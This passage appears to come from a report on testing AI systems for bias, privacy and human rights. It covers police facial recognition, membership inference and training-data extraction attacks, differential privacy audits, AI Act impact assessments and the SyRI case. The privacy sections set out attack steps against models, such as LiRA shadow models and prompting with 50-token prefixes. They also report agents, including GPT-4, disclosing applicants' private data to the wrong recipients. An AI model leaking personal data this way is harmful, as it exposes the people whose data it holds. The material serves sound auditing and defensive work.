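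The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard about the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec, which makes the software, said later versions had significantly reduced the bias. The police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available.

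Tests of other police systems also show that bias results depend on the threshold. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, notes that the software London's police use on live video showed no significant variation between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56 it produced more false matches for Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A Home Office *Summary* (2025) of tests on the planned replacement for the national database reports that the new system also has settings with no significant variation. A buyer told that an algorithm passed a bias test therefore also needs to know which setting it passed at and whether the police will use that setting. Some forces do act on such risks; Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias problems,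 according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

For the existing database, the Home Office relied on human review. A trained operator and an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and the department reported that the police were confident this protected the public. It also asked the police inspectorate to check. The inspectors' findings came out in November 2026, a week after the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, not evidence, and that some acted on potential matches without making enough further enquiries.

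## Privacy: what leakage tests measure and what they miss

A system can violate people's privacy even if nobody can extract any data from it. If the benefits authority trained its model on medical records it had no right to use, the violation happened before the model existed, and testing the finished model would not reveal it. People use "privacy" to mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

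Secrecy of training data means that nobody can use a model to find out which records its developer trained it on, or what those records contain. Data protection is a set of legal duties. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, to keep to a stated purpose and to let people see what it holds on them. Contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which it is shared. Someone applying for disability benefits expects her doctor to send a diagnosis to the assessor, but not to her landlord.

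| Meaning of privacy | A breach in the benefits case | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of training data | Someone uses the model to learn that a neighbour's file was in the training set | Leakage tests on the model |
| Data protection | The authority trains the model on medical records without a legal basis | Data inventories, contracts, requests for access |
| Contextual integrity | An AI assistant mentions an applicant's diagnosis in a letter to her landlord | Trials of what the system sends to whom |

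Leakage tests measure secrecy. They are relevant to the GDPR requirement that organisations keep personal data secure, but they provide no evidence on most other data protection duties. Few developers publish even these tests when they release a model.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and learns only whether it was in the training data, but that fact can be sensitive. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that a person has the disease. If the authority had trained a model only on people it had investigated for fraud, knowing that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they had been investigated.

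One of the strongest methods is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. To attack a single applicant's record, the tester takes these steps:

1. Train many imitations of the model, called shadow models, on similar data, some with the applicant's record and some without it.
2. Note the probability, *p*, that each shadow model gives to the correct answer for her, and convert it into a score, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).
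3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from shadow models trained with her record and another to the scores from those trained without it.
4. Get the real model's score for her and calculate how much better it fits the "with" curve than the "without" curve.

Suppose the scores centre on 3.5 (a probability of 97%) with her record and on 1.4 (80%) without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the real model gives 96%, a score of 3.2, that result is nearly five times as likely with her record in the training data as without it. The tester repeats this for many people and reports two rates. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attack identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it mistakes for training records.

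How much an attacker learns also depends on what share of the people they check were in the training data. Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. If half of the people checked were in the training data, 91% of the attack's positive guesses are right. The figure falls to 53% if one in ten were, and to 9% if one in a hundred were. Researchers usually test on an even split, and Jebreel and Sánchez criticise this because training sets tend to be a small part of a larger population.

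### Training-data extraction

Extraction is a more direct attack, in which the tester tries to make a model reproduce text from its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The tester takes a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50.

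A test that prompts a model only once can understate the risk of leakage, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If a model completes a caseworker's note correctly 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing the correct version at least once, but may not know which version is correct.

A correct continuation does not prove that the model memorised the passage. The closing lines of the authority's standard letters are so predictable that a model could produce them without having seen a particular letter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar text from outside the training data. A passage counts as extracted only if the model gives it a higher probability than its predictability would explain.

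Outsiders often don't have a list of a model's training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) argues that they can still prove extraction if the model's output matches a long, distinctive passage, because chance could not plausibly produce the match. Personal facts are often too short for this argument. A correct ten-digit phone number is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a correct statement that an applicant has depression may be one, because the diagnosis is common.

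### Differential privacy and its audit

Both attacks share a weakness with adversarial tests of robustness: a failed attack does not rule out a better one. Differential privacy offers a guarantee against all attackers, much as a certified radius does for changes to an input. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of models that the training could produce. In words, including one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each record can change the model during training and then adding random noise.

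The definition limits membership inference directly. Let *D* contain an applicant's record and *D*′ leave it out, and let *S* be all the models that would lead the attacker to guess "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table ignores δ, which developers normally make tiny.

| ε | Most members an attacker can find at a 1% FPR | At a 0.01% FPR |
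|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 8 | No limit | 30% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the bound at a 1% false positive rate is 2,981%, which rules nothing out because no rate can exceed 100%. The bound still restricts an attacker who can tolerate hardly any false positives. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε therefore tells a buyer very little. Jebreel and Sánchez treat an ε of 1 or less as meaningful, but note that the method needs a lot of computing power and makes models less accurate, which discourages developers from using it. Accuracy may fall most for small groups, because the method deliberately weakens patterns that only a few records support.

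The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If an applicant has filed ten claims and the authority treats each as a separate record with ε = 1, the guarantee for all ten together may be as weak as ε = 10. The authority can avoid this by defining a record as everything it holds on one person.

An auditor can use the same bound in reverse to check a developer's claim. Rearranged, it gives

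ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

If an attack finds 10% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3, ignoring δ and sampling error. A developer who claimed ε = 1 would have made a mistake, perhaps in the code that adds the noise.

Sampling error weakens the conclusion. If the auditor tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the true positive rate could plausibly be as low as 8.2% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%. The auditor could be confident only that ε is at least about 1.5, which still contradicts the claim that it is 1. Even a very low result could not confirm the claim, because this kind of audit only puts a lower bound on ε.

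### Results on large language models

The authority's fraud model is small enough for a tester to train hundreds of shadow models. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), the cost of doing the same for a large language model remains the main obstacle to routine audits. Researchers have therefore mostly used weaker attacks, and when these performed poorly, it was unclear whether the models were safe or the attacks were bad.

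In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of moderate size, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and attacked them with LiRA. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

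The attack did better than guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. On the largest model, it was only 0.55. Training a model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. An organisation that fine-tunes a language model with several passes through a small set of case files should therefore expect more leakage than these averages suggest.

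Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in a model's training data and how easily they could extract it, so a model that does well on one test still needs the other.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but many compared old texts the model had seen with newer texts it had not, so an attack could score well by recognising the date. The authority would make the same mistake if it trained on claims from 2023 and used claims from 2026 as the non-members, because benefit rates and forms change.

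*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed this flaw by matching members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. It used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. A simple classifier trained only on the words of the two sets, without access to the model, separated them no better than chance. On these matched sets, the best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the sets, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, which is more than the gap between chance (0.5) and the best matched result.

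Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, report a much higher average AUC of 0.873 across six models, including GPT-4o. They turned each text into multiple-choice questions and used the model's answers to infer whether the text was in its training data. The score may be higher because quizzes capture something that other attacks miss, or because the models and datasets differ from those in *OLMo-Detect*. But a score this high needs the same check with a classifier that never sees the model, because otherwise a difference between the training texts and the other texts could be mistaken for memorization.

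AUC can also hide serious leakage. An attack that identifies 5% of members with certainty and learns nothing about the rest has an AUC of 0.525, which looks harmless. An attack can also have a much higher AUC but identify few members when false positives are kept low. In one experiment in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), an attack with an AUC of 0.72 found only 5.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that the usual metrics systematically fail to measure how much a model has memorised.

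Jebreel and Sánchez also raised doubts about LiRA on smaller models when they retested it on classifiers of images and shopping records. Ordinary measures against overfitting, which developers already use to make a model work better on new data, greatly weakened the attack. When the researchers trained the same model again, the list of people the attack identified most confidently also changed considerably. The authority can therefore use LiRA to compare the overall leakage of two versions of its model, but it should not rely on a single run to decide which applicants are at risk.

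### Agents that disclose information in the wrong context

An AI agent can violate privacy without leaking any training data. Suppose the authority gives an agent access to an applicant's file and asks it to get proof of her rent. The agent needs to give the landlord her name and address. If it also tells the landlord that she has applied for a disability benefit, a membership inference test on the underlying model would not detect the disclosure, because the information came from her file, not from the training data.

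Contextual integrity can describe the error. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists five features of an information flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. The landlord was the wrong recipient for the information about her disability, although the agent had permission to read it. The paper also counts it as a privacy violation when an agent uses information for an incompatible purpose or discloses more than the task requires.

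To test for leakage, researchers give an agent a fictional file and a task, then check what it sends. They need to score the task as well as the disclosures, because an agent can avoid every leak by sending nothing. *Loyal Agents* (2026) summarises several such tests. In ConfAIde, from 2024, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time, though a buyer can learn little about current models from a result that old. A later benchmark, PrivacyLens, showed substantial leakage even when agents were instructed to protect privacy. But training can help. Lan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for following sharing norms, which substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures without harming its work.

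Newer tests cover situations that single-prompt tests do not. *Got a Secret?* (2026) placed agents in groups and found that they became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. *IDP-Bench* (2026) concerns information about other people, which matters for benefits applications because they usually describe a whole household. An agent may also face an opponent who probes for facts to use against the person it represents, and *Loyal Agents* argues that norms of sharing do not cover this case.

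These tests have no ready-made oracle, as robustness tests do, because someone has to decide which disclosures are appropriate. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) explains that some benchmarks take their answers from laws such as the GDPR or the US rules on health records. Verdicts based on law carry more weight, but they cover only the norms that legislators have written down. *MPCI-Bench* also cites research on the gap between what models judge appropriate and what they do when carrying out a task. The authority should therefore test the messages an agent sends, rather than only asking it whether a landlord ought to know about a disability.

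### Violations that leave no trace in the model

**Unlawful collection.** A differentially private model with an ε of 0.1 would pass any leakage test, even if the authority had bought the training data from somebody who stole it. Evidence of unlawful collection lies in contracts, logs and the data itself, and the people affected can sometimes obtain it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers used their GDPR right of access to defend their rights as workers.

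That route may narrow. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would make it easier for organisations to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. This change is in the data part of the package, which is not yet in force, although the AI part is. Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

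**Reuse for a new purpose.** Suppose tenants gave the authority their income details to get a housing subsidy, and the authority later uses those details to train the fraud model. The model may reveal nothing about any tenant. Whether the reuse is lawful depends on facts outside the model: the purpose for which the authority collected the data, what it told the tenants and whether a law permits the new use.

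According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), EU governments agreed in October 2026 that organisations should be able to develop and run AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". The European Parliament doesn't expect to adopt its own position until February 2027, so the text may change. Privacy campaigner Max Schrems had warned in September that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations" (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026).

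Schrems's description overstates the governments' version, which would still require developers to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned and would let those people object. But the developer does the weighing first, and people rarely object to a use they do not know about.

The same text would make leakage tests more useful in one respect. It would allow sensitive data, such as health records, in the training data only if it was there incidentally, and a developer who found any would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs. An extraction test could provide evidence of whether the developer had done so.

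A model can reveal a sensitive trait of someone who was never in its training data. Suppose 10% of all applicants have a disability, but 60% of those who ask for large-print letters and live near a certain clinic do. A model that learns this pattern can infer from two harmless facts that a new applicant probably has a disability. Differential privacy would not prevent this, because removing any one record leaves the pattern in place.

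Testers can measure this risk by training a second model to predict disability from the fraud system's inputs and scores, then checking how far it beats the 10% base rate. To score the predictions, however, they need to know which applicants have a disability.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

Equity tests need the same kind of information, but the GDPR prohibits organisations from using data on ethnicity, health and certain other characteristics unless an exception applies.

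Guessing people's ethnicity is a poor solution to the problem. Suppose the authority infers ethnicity from surnames and wrongly places 10% of group A in group B and 20% of group B in group A. The false positive rates of 7.4% and 15.6% in the earlier example would then appear to be 7.8% and 12.7%, and the measured gap would shrink from 8.2 percentage points to about 5. The authority would also have made a sensitive inference about every applicant.

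The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that rule with Article 4a. It extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to providers and deployers of AI that is not high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that bias can also arise from how a deployer uses a system, or in other tools, such as those that score applications for permits. So an authority that bought its fraud system can now rely on Article 4a.

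The permission is exceptional, and the use of the data must be "strictly necessary". The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
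- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The EU nearly dropped the requirement that the use of sensitive data be strictly necessary. The Commission's November 2025 proposal referred to "appropriate safeguards", according to a Council of the EU document. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the requirement, the National Law Review reports, and the member states then restored the stricter wording, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

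Article 4a already applies, but the duties of providers of high-risk systems, including examining their data for bias, do not start until 2 December 2027 for systems like the authority's. The article expressly does not oblige deployers, or providers of other AI, to test for bias. Before that date, an authority may collect the data it needs for a fairness test, but the AI Act does not require it to run one.

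Strict necessity still allows useful tests. Comparing the two groups' false positive rates takes about 230 honest applicants from each. Since honest members of group B make up 18% of all applicants, the authority could ask a random sample of about 1,300 of the 10,000 applicants for their ethnicity. It would need to ask more people if some declined, and those who declined might differ from those who answered.

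Two of the conditions may hinder good testing. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents the authority from giving the data to an outside auditor. The auditor would have to send test code to the authority and accept the totals it returned, as the journalists in Amsterdam did.

The duty to delete the data also makes monitoring harder. An authority that deletes its data on ethnicity after correcting a bias cannot tell whether the bias has returned, as it did in Amsterdam. To check, the authority would have to ask a new sample of applicants for their ethnicity and show again that it needed the data.

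## Human rights: legal tests and impact assessments

Strict necessity, the condition that Article 4a sets for using sensitive data, is a demanding version of a test that courts apply when a public authority restricts somebody's rights. The test does not apply to absolute rights, which no aim can justify interfering with. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, prohibits torture even in wartime, so a court that finds torture does not consider whether it was justified.

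Most of the rights at stake in the benefits case, such as respect for private life, are qualified, which means an authority may interfere with them if it can justify doing so. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) explain in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* that under the EU Charter any restriction must be proportionate and must also respect the essence of the right. A law that let the authority stop payments and barred applicants from going to court would probably fail on the second requirement alone, however much fraud it prevented.

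### How a court reviews an interference

A court reviewing the authority's system would normally go through five steps. Suitability, necessity and balance together make up the proportionality test.

| Step | Question in the benefits case | What a test can show | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a published law allow the scoring? | Almost nothing | Whether applicants could foresee from the law what would happen to them |
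| Legitimate aim | Is preventing fraud a permitted reason? | Nothing | Whether fraud prevention is the real aim |
| Suitability | Does the scoring help to find fraud? | How much more fraud it finds than random checks | How much help is enough |
| Necessity | Would something less intrusive work about as well? | How the alternatives perform on the same applications | Which alternatives to consider, and how much lost detection to accept |
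| Balance | Is the gain worth what it costs applicants? | How many honest people wait, for how long, and in which groups | How much weight each side deserves, and whether the safeguards are adequate |

Suitability is the easiest step to test. The system from the fairness example flags 1,200 of 10,000 applicants and finds 360 of the 600 fraud cases. Investigators who picked 1,200 applicants at random would find about 72 cases. The system finds five times as many, which should satisfy most courts on this step.

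Testers can also help a lot in assessing necessity. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines necessity as a "fact-based assessment" of a measure's effectiveness and of whether other options are less intrusive. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) quotes this definition. Suppose the system reads every applicant's bank transactions. The authority could retrain it without that data and have it flag the same number of people. If the new version finds 348 fraud cases, 12 fewer than the original, the authority has examined the transactions of 10,000 people to find only 12 more cases. The test provides both numbers, but somebody still has to decide whether 12 cases justify the intrusion.

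A comparison of models will never include alternatives outside the software, such as continuing to pay applicants during an investigation. A three-month trial of continued payment would show how much money the authority failed to recover. A court could then ask why honest applicants, rather than the authority, should bear the cost of the delay.

The balance also depends on whether an applicant whom the system wrongly flags can get an explanation and a remedy. Testers cannot provide the remedy themselves, but they can check whether the complaints procedure works, for instance by timing how long a justified complaint takes to result in a payment.

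### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. It linked records from municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other bodies, and produced a "risk report" on anyone it marked as worth investigating. Several civil society organisations and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union joined them. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the ECHR, which protects private and family life.

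The court left open whether the legislation was clear enough to serve as a legal basis, because the legislation failed on another ground. Nobody disputed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The court also accepted that there was a pressing social need, citing uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* found this part of the ruling somewhat disappointing.

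The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court answered that the state did not have to establish beforehand that the instrument worked. Evidence on suitability, the easiest step to test, would therefore have made little difference.

The legislation failed because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. It allowed the state to process 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. The state kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adjust their behaviour. It did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a risk report on them, although such a report could stay on file for two years.

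The state told the court that inspectors had validated the risk models and that the indicators had worked in practice. The court could not check either claim, because neither the legislation nor the state's evidence explained how the inspectors had validated the models. The state had used SyRI only in what officials called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased links with low income or an immigrant background. Without access to the model, the court could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. An internal human check for false positives did not satisfy the court, because the public could not see how the final selection worked.

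The court also criticised how the state had assessed necessity. Each participating body decided for itself whether its data were needed, and no independent party reviewed the combined set before processing began. An advisory group looked at projects, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

The court did not ban fraud scoring, and it held that risk profiles are not in themselves contrary to Article 8. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or made too many errors, and it refused to order the state to disclose the models. It left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for secrecy, so a state that gave an independent reviewer full access might have had a better case. The lesson for the benefits authority is that its test results carry little weight in court if no outsider can examine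 how it obtained them.

### The argument that testing cannot verify rights

A sceptic could take the SyRI case as a sign that testing is the wrong tool for human rights. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether a system violates a right depends on where and how an organisation uses it.
2. Rights are open to interpretation and can conflict, so somebody has to balance them.
3. Rights belong to individuals, whereas test results describe groups.
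4. A test compares a system's behaviour under set conditions with a standard that somebody fixed in advance.
5. So no test can establish that a system respects human rights.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) supports the premises about context and balancing. It describes fundamental rights as often undetermined, and as frequently in tension with one another and with economic or political aims.

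The dependence on context is a good reason not to certify a general-purpose model as "rights-respecting" once and for all, but systems can still be tested in the offices that use them. Ferrigno and colleagues themselves propose starting with a broad scenario, such as law enforcement, narrowing it to specific ones, such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence, and asking what could go wrong in each. Scenarios this specific are detailed enough for a tester to try out.

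Balancing is a more serious obstacle because there is no test oracle for a fair balance. An authority can settle part of the question beforehand by deciding which right prevails in a certain type of conflict, which Ferrigno and colleagues call definitional balancing. They combine it with "defeasible" reasoning, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion, so a court may reject a balance that the authority's testers had treated as settled.

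Testers can examine individual cases as well as averages. In the benefits case, the system delays 840 of 9,400 honest applicants, or 8.9%, but testers cannot tell from that figure which of them fell behind with the rent. If the law entitles each flagged applicant to a letter giving reasons, testers can check all 1,200 files, and a single missing letter is a breach. They can also follow up the applicants who waited longest instead of reporting the typical wait.

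Testing therefore cannot establish that a system complies with human rights, but it can reveal a breach or undermine a justification. If the authority finds that the bank data add nothing, it can no longer argue that it needs them. A lack of usable evidence can also count against an authority. In the SyRI case, the court could not accept assurances that it had no way to check.

In 2025, Lewis and colleagues wrote that experience of testing products for conformity with fundamental rights was "extremely rare". They attributed this partly to the task being new. When the GDPR arrived, organisations could build on data protection principles from an earlier law, but there is no comparable set of principles for the other rights in the AI Act. If they are right, some of the difficulty should diminish with practice.

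A benchmark can test a language model's knowledge of human rights by giving it written cases and asking which right is at stake or whether the state has violated it. The correct answers come from court judgments or legal experts. A high score would show that the model recognises violations when somebody describes them, but not that it avoids causing them, because a model can judge a disclosure inappropriate and still make it when carrying out a task. Such questions also supply the relevant facts, whereas the main problem in the SyRI case was that the court could not get them.

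### The fundamental rights impact assessment

An impact assessment is a structured inquiry into how a planned use may affect people and what the organisation will do about it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, often called a FRIA. The duty falls on deployers, since they know the setting in which they will use the system. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI, except AI for critical infrastructure such as power grids. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

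The benefits authority therefore has to carry out a FRIA before it first uses its system. The text of the article, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires it to describe:

- the procedures in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the people and groups whom the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
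- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain

Test results belong mainly under the risks of harm, where the authority could report its false positive rates for groups A and B. Under the article, deployers must take account of information from the provider, but FRA's interviews suggest that this information may cover only a few rights.

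Necessity and proportionality are missing from the list. An authority could fully describe its procedures, risks and complaint handling without considering whether a less intrusive system would be enough. The GDPR partly fills this gap. It requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk uses of personal data, which must cover both necessity and proportionality. Pandit and Rintamäki found that 22 of the 25 high-risk uses they identified in the AI Act need a DPIA and that the other three may need one. Article 27 lets a deployer refer to its DPIA or copy parts of it into the FRIA.

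A form that combines data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments can make the missing questions harder to skip. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from dpdenxarxa.cat, a Catalan data protection site, has sections on necessity, proportionality and the opinions of the people whose data the organisation uses. These sections are all in the data protection part, so an authority concerned with another right, such as the right to social protection, would have to extend the analysis to cover it.

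The range of rights is also much wider than in earlier assessments. Lewis and colleagues note that these usually dealt with one right or a group of related rights, such as data protection or gender equality. A recital of the AI Act mentions 17 rights, which correspond to 23 articles of the Charter. Lewis and colleagues think the Act could affect every substantive right in the Charter.

Ferrigno and colleagues point out that an assessment can also be too narrow if a deployer looks only for uses that would break a specific legal obligation, which assesses the effect on rights only indirectly. They argue for assessing the damage to rights directly as well. In the benefits case, a three-week delay might break no deadline in the benefit rules and still leave an applicant without money for food.

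The official template is not finished. The EU's AI Office drafted it with advice from FRA. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* gives 16 November 2026 as the publication date and 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. The AI Office invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems, and applications closed on 4 December. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the completed form to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

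### HUDERIA and the scoring of severity

The Council of Europe has developed a broader method, HUDERIA, which covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into four linked parts. A project team first answers questions about the system and its setting to get an initial idea of the risks. It then identifies and involves the people affected, assesses the impacts with them, and builds an assurance case, a structured argument that the evidence supports its claims.

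The first part determines how much work follows. In the Turing proposal, simple rules turn the team's answers into a report that lists the rights to examine and the actions to take. The finished HUDERIA has a similar stage, called COBRA (context-based risk analysis). A small library using AI to recommend novels would need little further assessment, while the benefits authority would have to involve applicants and examine several rights in detail.

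According to *HUDERIA*, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the COBRA materials a year later. Both are guidance that states may adapt or ignore. An organisation can therefore do a poor assessment and still call it a HUDERIA assessment without legal consequence.

HUDERIA uses four established concepts for assessing risks to human rights. Scale is how serious the harm is for each person, scope is how many people it affects, probability is how likely it is, and reversibility is how far anyone can put it right. Tests of the authority's system provide evidence on scope (840 honest people delayed) and probability (15.6% for an honest applicant in group B). They provide little evidence on scale and reversibility, which depend partly on applicants' savings. Back payment largely makes up for a delay unless the applicant has lost her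 home in the meantime. The authority has to ask applicants or look at evictions to learn how many lost their homes while waiting.

Assessors disagree about whether to turn such ratings into numbers. Pandit and Rintamäki describe a proposal by Inverardi and colleagues to calculate a score from survey answers, using a matrix for the impact on each right. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) offers EU-funded researchers a method, though it is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that this method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights.

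There are good reasons not to average or multiply risk scores. Suppose the authority rates the risk to eight rights from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), giving seven of them a 1 and the right to an effective remedy a 4. The average is below 1.4, which makes the system look nearly harmless, although applicants may have no way to challenge a wrongful flag. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an almost certain nuisance (4 × 1) the same score as an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 4).

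Ratings in words avoid these errors but still depend on the rater. An authority could have two teams assess the same system separately and compare the results before relying on either. Software can at least make the procedure consistent. The Catalan data protection authority released a free tool in October 2026 that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

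### How affected people take part

A three-week delay might seem minor to caseworkers but probably not to a tenant who is already behind with the rent, and she knows more about the consequences. Leslie and colleagues therefore have project teams and affected people work together to assess how severe a harm is and plan how to reduce it.

Under their procedure, the project team first identifies who has a stake in the system. Team members then consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice, decide what they want from the engagement and choose a method, such as interviews or a panel. Later in the project, they return to the people they consulted to review its progress. The benefits authority could show applicants a draft of the letter sent to flagged people and ask whether they would know what to do next.

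Article 27 does not require any of this. Ferrigno and colleagues describe a duty to involve equality bodies, consumer organisations and others, with six weeks for their input, but the text of Article 27 contains no such duty. A deployer can list the groups its system is likely to affect without speaking to anyone in them.

Consultation can also start too late to change much. Eke, Chavarriaga and Stahl (2025), in *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI*, reviewed 39 documents on how to assess the impact of AI. The documents regularly mention involving stakeholders but rarely address who defines the problem, whose knowledge counts or who benefits. The paper focuses mainly on countries in the Global South that import both AI systems and the methods for assessing them, but the same weakness could affect the benefits case. An authority that asks applicants how long a delay they can tolerate is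 already assuming that it should score them for fraud. Some applicants might reply that most wrong claims come from a confusing form.

People also need to know that a system affects them before they can take part. Under SyRI, someone could be the subject of a risk report for two years without hearing about it. Having a voice in policy also does not guarantee a right to sue. The Dutch council that represents benefit claimants in discussions with the government helped bring the SyRI case, but the court ruled its claim and those of the two individual plaintiffs inadmissible. The organisations whose claims the court accepted won.

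### Whether assessments become paperwork

Critics of impact assessments fear that organisations will fill in the form after deciding to use the system. There is no record yet of how deployers carry out the AI Act's version, because the duty has not begun. Eke and colleagues examined instructions for assessments rather than completed assessments, so their review cannot show whether the critics are right either.

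In the SyRI case, the state had carried out a single DPIA for the legislation as a whole and argued that it did not need one for each project. The court did not accept this without further explanation. The assessment dated from before the GDPR applied, and the court could not tell whether it met the GDPR's requirements. The state had run only five projects under the legislation, so assessing each one would not have been a heavy burden. The case shows that an organisation can have an assessment on file that does not cover the neighbourhood it is about to investigate, though a single case cannot show how common this is.

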